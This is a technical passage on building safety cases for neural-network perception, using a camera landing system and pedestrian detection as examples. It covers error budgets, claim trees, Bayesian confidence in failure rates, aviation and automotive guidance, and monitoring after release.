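| Assumption | Signal | Threshold | Response and deadline | Responsible |
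|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise is small enough | Protection level, every image | 10 m | Withdraw the position before the next image | Navigation computer |
| The corners fit one runway | Statistic $s$, every image | 13.8 | Withdraw the position before the next image | Navigation computer |
| The image is recent | Time stamp, every image | 0.2 s | Withdraw the position at once | Navigation computer |
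| Visibility is within the permitted range | Visibility sensor, every second | Minimum for the landing | Warn the pilot within 1 s | Pilot |

False alarms from separate monitors add up. If every alarm forced the pilot to take over, false alarms from the residual check alone would force a takeover in about one approach in 17, as calculated earlier for 60 independent images and a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 per image.

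The system can instead discard each suspicious image immediately but warn the pilot only after ten in a row. At 30 images per second, ten images take a third of a second, during which the other instruments have to supply the position. This delay must fit within the permitted warning time. Waiting for ten images would remove fewer false alarms than it would if the images were independent, because consecutive images share conditions.

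## Arguing from the estimate to a safety claim

Withdrawing every position whose bound exceeds 10 m makes a landing safe enough only if 10 m is the right limit, 1 in 1,000 is a strict enough rate, and the bound holds in the weather the aircraft meets. A safety case has to justify all three conditions. Aravantinos and Schlicht point out in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain* that safety is a property of a whole car, train or aircraft, so no technique by itself makes a neural network safe. Safety engineers therefore start with the accidents they want to prevent and derive the requirements for a network last.

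### Deriving the limit and the rate

The hazard in the example is that the aircraft follows a wrong position off the side of the runway. Suppose the runway is 45 m wide, so its edge is 22.5 m from the centreline. The outer wheels are 4 m from the middle of the aircraft, the steering can be off by 5.5 m, and the designers want 3 m of pavement to spare. The position error may then be at most

$$22.5-4-5.5-3=10\text{ m}.$$

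Subtracting the full steering error is cautious. The designers could set a wider limit by assuming that the two errors rarely coincide, but they would need evidence for this, and a gusty crosswind might cause both.

For the rate, they can adapt a method for self-driving cars. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, divide the allowed crash rate among dangerous situations. For each one they multiply how often it arises, how often the perception error occurs in it, and how often a crash follows. Suppose wrong camera positions may cause 1 accident in 2 million landings. In 1 landing in 20, visibility is too poor for the pilot to check the position by eye, and 1 in 100 undetected errors above 10 m then ends off the runway. The allowed rate of such errors is

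$$\frac{1/2{,}000{,}000}{1/20\times 1/100}=\frac{1}{1{,}000}.$$

This is a rate per landing in poor visibility, so an average over all weather cannot support it. If one misleading image could cause the accident, each of the 60 images in an approach would need an error rate of 1 in 60,000. The example's rate of 1 in 1,000 images is enough only if errors affect whole approaches at once or isolated errors do no harm.

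The severity of a failure also depends on whether the system gives a warning. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) classifies the failures of a camera system that looks for other aircraft. The report is joint work by EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, and Daedalean, a company that builds such systems. If the system stops working and warns the pilots, the failure is Minor. Misleading output without a warning is Hazardous when another aircraft is on a collision course. On a fully autonomous aircraft, misleading output is Catastrophic, and losing the system is Hazardous when there is a threat, even if the system gives a warning. The safety case for a landing system without a pilot therefore cannot assume that withdrawing the output is always safe.

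### A pedestrian's position within 50 cm

Salay and colleagues quote an example by Gauerhof and colleagues in which a car must stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. One resulting requirement is that the detector locate the pedestrian to within 50 cm. Such a number could come from an error budget like this invented one, in which the car aims to stop 1 m short of the pedestrian, its brakes may overshoot by 30 cm, and its estimate of its own position may be off by 20 cm, which leaves 50 cm for the detector's error.

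The requirement doesn't specify a miss rate, so no test could show that a detector meets it. If the errors are Gaussian, the standard deviation could be at most 15 cm for a miss rate of 1 in 1,000, and at most 9.4 cm for 1 in 10 million. The rate might apply only to errors that place the pedestrian too far away, since placing the pedestrian too close makes the car stop early.

The requirement must also specify a distance and a duration. Salay and colleagues note that a detection error close to the car may be dangerous while the same error far away is harmless, so they define dangerous patterns over a sequence of images, such as missing an object within 20 m in at least 30% of them. The landing team could define a dangerous approach as one with undetected errors above 10 m in at least 30% of its images. If such errors occur in an average of 1 in 1,000 images, then at most about 1 approach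 in 300 is dangerous, however the errors cluster.

Some requirements start out much vaguer, such as "contribute to defensive driving". Sicking and colleagues, who cite this example, turn such requirements into measurable acceptance criteria before choosing an uncertainty estimator.

### Dividing the risk between two systems

A backup system seems to allow each part a much higher failure rate. If the camera and a second instrument each fail in 1 approach in 1,000, and the failures are independent, both fail in 1 approach in a million. But suppose 5% of approaches are foggy and both instruments fail only in fog, each in 1 foggy approach in 50. Each still fails in 1 approach in 1,000 overall, but both fail together in

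$$0.05\times\frac{1}{50}\times\frac{1}{50}=\frac{1}{50{,}000},$$

which is 20 times the expected rate, even though the failures are independent within fog. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, call the division of a reliability requirement between such systems an open challenge for this reason.

### A claim tree for the landing system

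A claim tree divides a top claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each directly. Salay and colleagues follow Rushby's suggestion that the smaller claims should logically imply the larger one, so that only the lowest claims depend on generalising from tests.

In the example, the top claim is that the system relies on a position with an error above 10 m, without a timely warning, in at most 1 of every 1,000 images during use.

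| Sub-claim | Evidence | Finding that would defeat it | Allowance per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors up to 10 m are tolerable | Hazard analysis; simulated landings with added errors | A 9 m error takes a simulated aircraft off the runway | – |
| The test flights represent real use | Comparison of weather, light and runways with flight records | Real flights include wet runways at dusk, and the tests do not | – |
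| The bound holds in each permitted condition | Separate tests for clear air, fog and rain | Fog fails its test, even if the overall rate passes | 0.6 |
| Monitors detect images outside the operational design domain | Tests with grass strips, snow and excluded runway types | Monitors accept 1 in 4 such images | 0.2 |
| The fallback takes over in time | Measured delays; flight tests with sudden withdrawals | The autopilot goes on using a withdrawn position | 0.1 |
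| The aircraft runs the system that the team tested | Same images processed on both computers; review of units and formulas | The two computers give σ values that differ by a factor of √2 | 0.1 |

The four allowances add up to 1 in 1,000. Adding them is valid even if the failures are dependent, because the chance that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their chances. Reserving part of the risk means the coverage test needs more data. To support a rate below 0.6 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, the team needs about 5,000 independent approaches in each condition without a miss, instead of 2,995.

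The share of out-of-domain images that the monitors are allowed to miss depends on how often such images occur. If 1 image in 500 is outside the domain, the monitors are allowed to miss 1 in 10 of those. This calculation is cautious because it counts every missed image as dangerous.

The first two claims have no allowance because each is either true or false for the whole fleet. Doubt about them lowers the assessor's confidence in the entire argument. Zhao and colleagues make the same distinction between how often a system fails and how sure an assessor is of that rate.

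They use conservative Bayesian inference to combine evidence from development with experience in use. The team states only how confident it is in some low failure rate, and the method assumes the worst distribution of failure rates that fits this statement. Suppose the team is 90% sure that the miss rate is at most 1 in 10,000. In the worst case, the other 10% of the probability lies just above the required 1 in 1,000. After $n$ independent approaches without a miss, the probability that the system meets the requirement is then at least

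$$\frac{0.9\times0.9999^{\,n}}{0.9\times0.9999^{\,n}+0.1\times0.999^{\,n}} .$$

The team starts out 90% sure and reaches 95% after 830 approaches. If it were only 50% sure at the start, it would need about 3,270. Most of the reduction comes from the initial 90%, so an assessor should examine the evidence for that figure as closely as the flight results.

### A machine-checked argument about enlarged boxes

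In *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021) checked a smaller argument with a theorem prover, a program that verifies each step of a proof. In their example, a detector draws boxes around pedestrians, and the car never enters a box. They call a detection safe if the predicted box contains the whole labelled box.

The usual score for boxes is the overlap divided by the total area the two boxes cover. It does not measure whether the predicted box contains the whole pedestrian, so it can rank an unsafe box above a safe one. For example, a predicted box that covers 60% of the labelled box and nothing else scores 0.6, although part of the pedestrian is exposed. A safe box that contains the whole labelled box but has 2.5 times its area scores only 0.4.

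The remedy enlarges every predicted box after detection. For each training image, a program finds how much wider and taller the predicted box must be to contain the label, then keeps the largest width and height factors across all the images. In the illustration these are 1.9 for width and 1.2 for height, so the area of every box more than doubles.

The first version of the argument had two premises:

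1. On all training images, the enlarged boxes contain the labels.
2. The training data faithfully represent the operational design domain.

The conclusion was that the enlarged boxes contain the pedestrians throughout that domain. The proof failed because the first premise is about labels and the conclusion is about pedestrians. Cheng and colleagues had to add that every label contains its pedestrian, and that if A contains B and B contains C, then A contains C. The prover then accepted the argument.

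Some safety engineers calculate confidence in a conclusion by combining their confidence in each premise. Here, that method could have given 100% if both original premises were certain, even though the conclusion did not follow from them. Cheng and colleagues therefore treat the result as an upper limit on confidence in the conclusion.

The landing system's claim tree has the same gap. Its coverage tests compare predictions with surveyed positions. If the survey at one airport is off by 2 m, a measured error of 10 m can be a true error of 12 m. The tree needs another claim, for example that surveyed positions are accurate to 0.1 m. The tests should then use a limit of 9.9 m instead of 10 m.

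The proof also depends on an assumption that Cheng and colleagues call extremely strong. Under their formula for the second premise, any property that holds for all training images also holds for all images in the domain. The property can use any function from images to boxes, including one that returns box A for training images and box B for all others. "The function returns A" holds for every training image, so by the formula it holds throughout the domain. The premise can therefore be true only if the training set already contains every image in the domain.

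A statistical premise would be weaker but achievable. Suppose the team took the largest width and height factors needed for $n$ held-out pedestrians that the detector had found. If new detected pedestrians were exchangeable with these, the probability that one would need a larger width or height factor would be at most $2/(n+1)$, or 1 in 1,000 for $n$ = 1,999. Training images cannot provide this guarantee because the detector was fitted to them.

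### What published guidance requires

No law obliges a developer to follow any of the documents below as they stand in late 2026, but some contain requirements that a developer must meet to claim conformity.

*Artificial Intelligence* (2024), also known as DIN SPEC 92005, is a document from DIN, the German standards institute, about uncertainty estimates in machine learning. One clause sets out requirements and recommendations on subjects such as statistical confidence, calibration, overconfidence and integration into the system. The annexes list calibration measures and corrections, and one use case is a drone that combines camera detections of a landing pad with other sensor data. According to *DIN SPEC 92005* by Fraunhofer IESE, which provided the working group's deputy chair, the document is free and also gives examples with "uncertainty wrappers". These estimate a model's uncertainty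 from outside the model, using additional information about the situation.

The advice in the EASA and Daedalean report is not binding, according to its disclaimer. Cima and colleagues want developers to define the set of cases to which a stated confidence applies, since 95% coverage over all flights is a different claim from 95% coverage in fog. They write that an uncertainty output makes sense only for inputs like the training data. They also want developers to analyse calibration carefully, especially if a filter will use the output. Because the theory behind interval methods assumes perfect training, they want developers to verify these methods by experiment.

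They associate aleatoric uncertainty with errors that are independent from one image to the next, and epistemic uncertainty with runs of errors where data are scarce or the task is intrinsically harder. Fog doesn't fit this division, because it makes the task intrinsically harder but adds aleatoric noise to many images in a row.

EASA's own rules are still proposals. EASA's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, link them to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) dates the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, to 10 November 2025. According to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*, the consultation was due to close in February and covered AI that assists people or works with them in a team. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reports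 a plan for a second proposal in 2026 that would apply the general framework to each area of aviation.

EASA also publishes a concept paper with guidance for developers. Waller dates the second issue to March 2024 in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*. EASA (2026) still called the third issue "proposed" in a paper for a September 2026 conference. Developers can use these texts to prepare, but the final requirements may differ.

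ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers safety-related properties of AI systems that can support a safety argument, but ISO states that it does not focus on the details of specific methods such as deep neural networks. It is a Publicly Available Specification, which ISO can publish faster than a full standard. Since February 2026 it has had status code 90.92, which means that ISO intends to revise it.

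AMLAS, a method from the University of York, gives developers a process and argument patterns for the safety case of a machine-learning component, but it is guidance rather than a standard. Salay and colleagues describe related work by Picardi and colleagues, in which each claim about a network needs further arguments that the requirements, model and test data are adequate. The test data should be "relevant, complete, accurate and balanced". To balance the set, the team deliberately includes fog more often than it occurs in real flights. The set is therefore useful for testing each condition separately, but the team would have to reweight the results to estimate an overall miss rate.

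### May a learned estimate carry safety weight?

Some engineers would let a learned estimate support a safety claim directly, while others would trust only independent checks. Cima and colleagues take the second approach in their design for an aircraft that uses a neural network to taxi along a runway centreline. A monitor can stop the aircraft if satellite and inertial navigation show it too far off course, or if the output of a conventional vision program conflicts with the network's. A learned detector of unfamiliar images can also stop the aircraft, but the designers do not trust it to enforce safety.

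A strong argument for this design is that a network can output a small σ on exactly the images it misreads, whereas fog and unusual runway markings do not affect a satellite receiver. Engineers can also analyse a simple monitor with established methods. If the monitor reliably catches every dangerous error, safety does not depend on the network's σ.

Cima and colleagues object that a simple monitor may not exist. Stopping a taxiing aircraft on a runway may not be safe, and recognising another aircraft or an obstacle may take a monitor as complex as the network. Switching between systems can also introduce new failures. Even a perfect monitor would only detect the network's failures, which does not show that the network works often enough to be useful. They conclude that the network, the tracking software and the detector of unfamiliar inputs should together meet a high assurance level. Daedalean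 has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the objection about complexity does not depend on that interest.

Aravantinos and Schlicht take a position between these two. They treat the uncertainty estimate as a fault detector, so it needs no probabilistic interpretation. They judge it by the share of faults it catches, which safety engineers call diagnostic coverage. Suppose 30 of 10,000 independent test images have errors above 10 m, and the landing system withdraws 27 of those positions, catching 90% of the faults and missing 3. At 95% confidence, the rate of missed faults is below 0.78 in 1,000. That would satisfy the overall limit of 1 in 1,000, but not the claim tree's limit of 0.6 in 1,000 for the bound. The team must also report how many good positions the system withdraws, because a system that withdraws every position would also catch every fault.

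The choice depends largely on how accurate the independent instrument is. A satellite position with errors of up to 20 m can differ from a perfect camera position by 20 m, so the check has to tolerate at least that difference. It would catch a 200 m error caused by the wrong runway but often miss a camera error of 15 m. The learned bound has to protect against errors of that size, and feasible tests can support a failure rate for the bound of about 1 in 1,000. To meet a requirement of 1 in 10 million, other checks would have to catch all but 1 in 10,000 of the errors that the bound misses. If no instrument can do this, the available evidence does not show that the landing system meets the requirement.

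### An assessor's checklist

| Question | Reason to reject the answer |
|---|---|
| To what unit and conditions does the miss rate apply? | "1 in 1,000" without "per image" or "per landing", or only an average over all weather |
| Where does the limit come from? | The team chose it because the network could meet it |
| Which variance enters the bound? | The noise variance alone, with nothing to cover model error |
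| How did the team divide the data? | Images from one flight appear in both training and test sets |
| When did the team set the acceptance criteria? | After seeing the test results |
| How many independent approaches support each condition? | The team counts images from the same approach separately |
| What supports the assumed tail? | A Gaussian multiplier far beyond the largest observed error |
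| How accurate are the labels? | No allowance for survey errors |
| Did a correction to σ also change the fault check? | The team did not repeat the fault tests afterwards |
| What happens after a withdrawal? | The case assumes a pilot or instrument that may be unavailable |
| Do the sub-claims imply the top claim? | The assessor can imagine all of them true and the top claim false |

### Monitoring after release

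Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance warn that a safety argument fixed at design time can quickly become obsolete. The landing team can keep checking coverage after release by comparing the camera's positions with a precise track reconstructed after each flight.

If the team counted only errors beyond the 99.9% bound, it would be slow to detect a problem. If errors grew to 1.2 times the stated σ, 500 independent approaches would produce about 3 such errors instead of 0.5, which could still be chance. The same change would put about 85 errors outside the 90% interval instead of 50. An alarm triggered by more than 70 of these errors would detect the change about 95% of the time and would rarely be false. This test may not detect a change that affects only the largest errors, so the team should also investigate every error beyond the 99.9% bound.

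Some changes in operating conditions can be detected before the true errors are known. In *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2023) trained a network to estimate an aircraft's distance from the centreline, using simulated images of one airport at noon on clear days. A separate statistical model used the network's features to predict the network's error and the uncertainty of that prediction. In conditions like those used to fit this model, 68% of errors were within one predicted standard deviation and 91% within two. The distribution of the predicted standard deviations shifted noticeably in fog and in clear evening light, which were not in the data used to fit the model.

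A landing team could watch for such shifts from the first foggy day. But 91% coverage at two standard deviations means about twice as many misses as a Gaussian would give, so the model is better for raising an alarm than for setting a bound.

Zhao and colleagues note that estimates of reliability from past use assume an unchanged system in an unchanged environment. Several events break that assumption and should reopen the safety case:

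| Event | What the team can no longer assume | What to do before relying on the system again |
|---|---|---|
| New camera or lens | σ and its correction suit the images | Recalibrate, retrain if necessary, and repeat the tests for every condition |
| Retraining, even with more data | Earlier tests and clean flights describe the current network | Repeat the coverage and fault tests and restart the count of clean approaches |
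| Drift in coverage or in the distribution of σ | Misses are as rare as stated | Exclude the affected conditions at once, find the cause and recalibrate on new data |
| New airport, season or flight procedure | The test flights represent real use | Collect and test flights there first |
| Different aircraft | 10 m is a tolerable error | Repeat the hazard analysis |
| New computer or compressed network | The aircraft runs what the team tested | Compare positions, σ values and delays on the same images |
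| A miss from an unknown cause | The list of faults is complete | Add the fault to the hazard analysis and test how often the monitors catch it |
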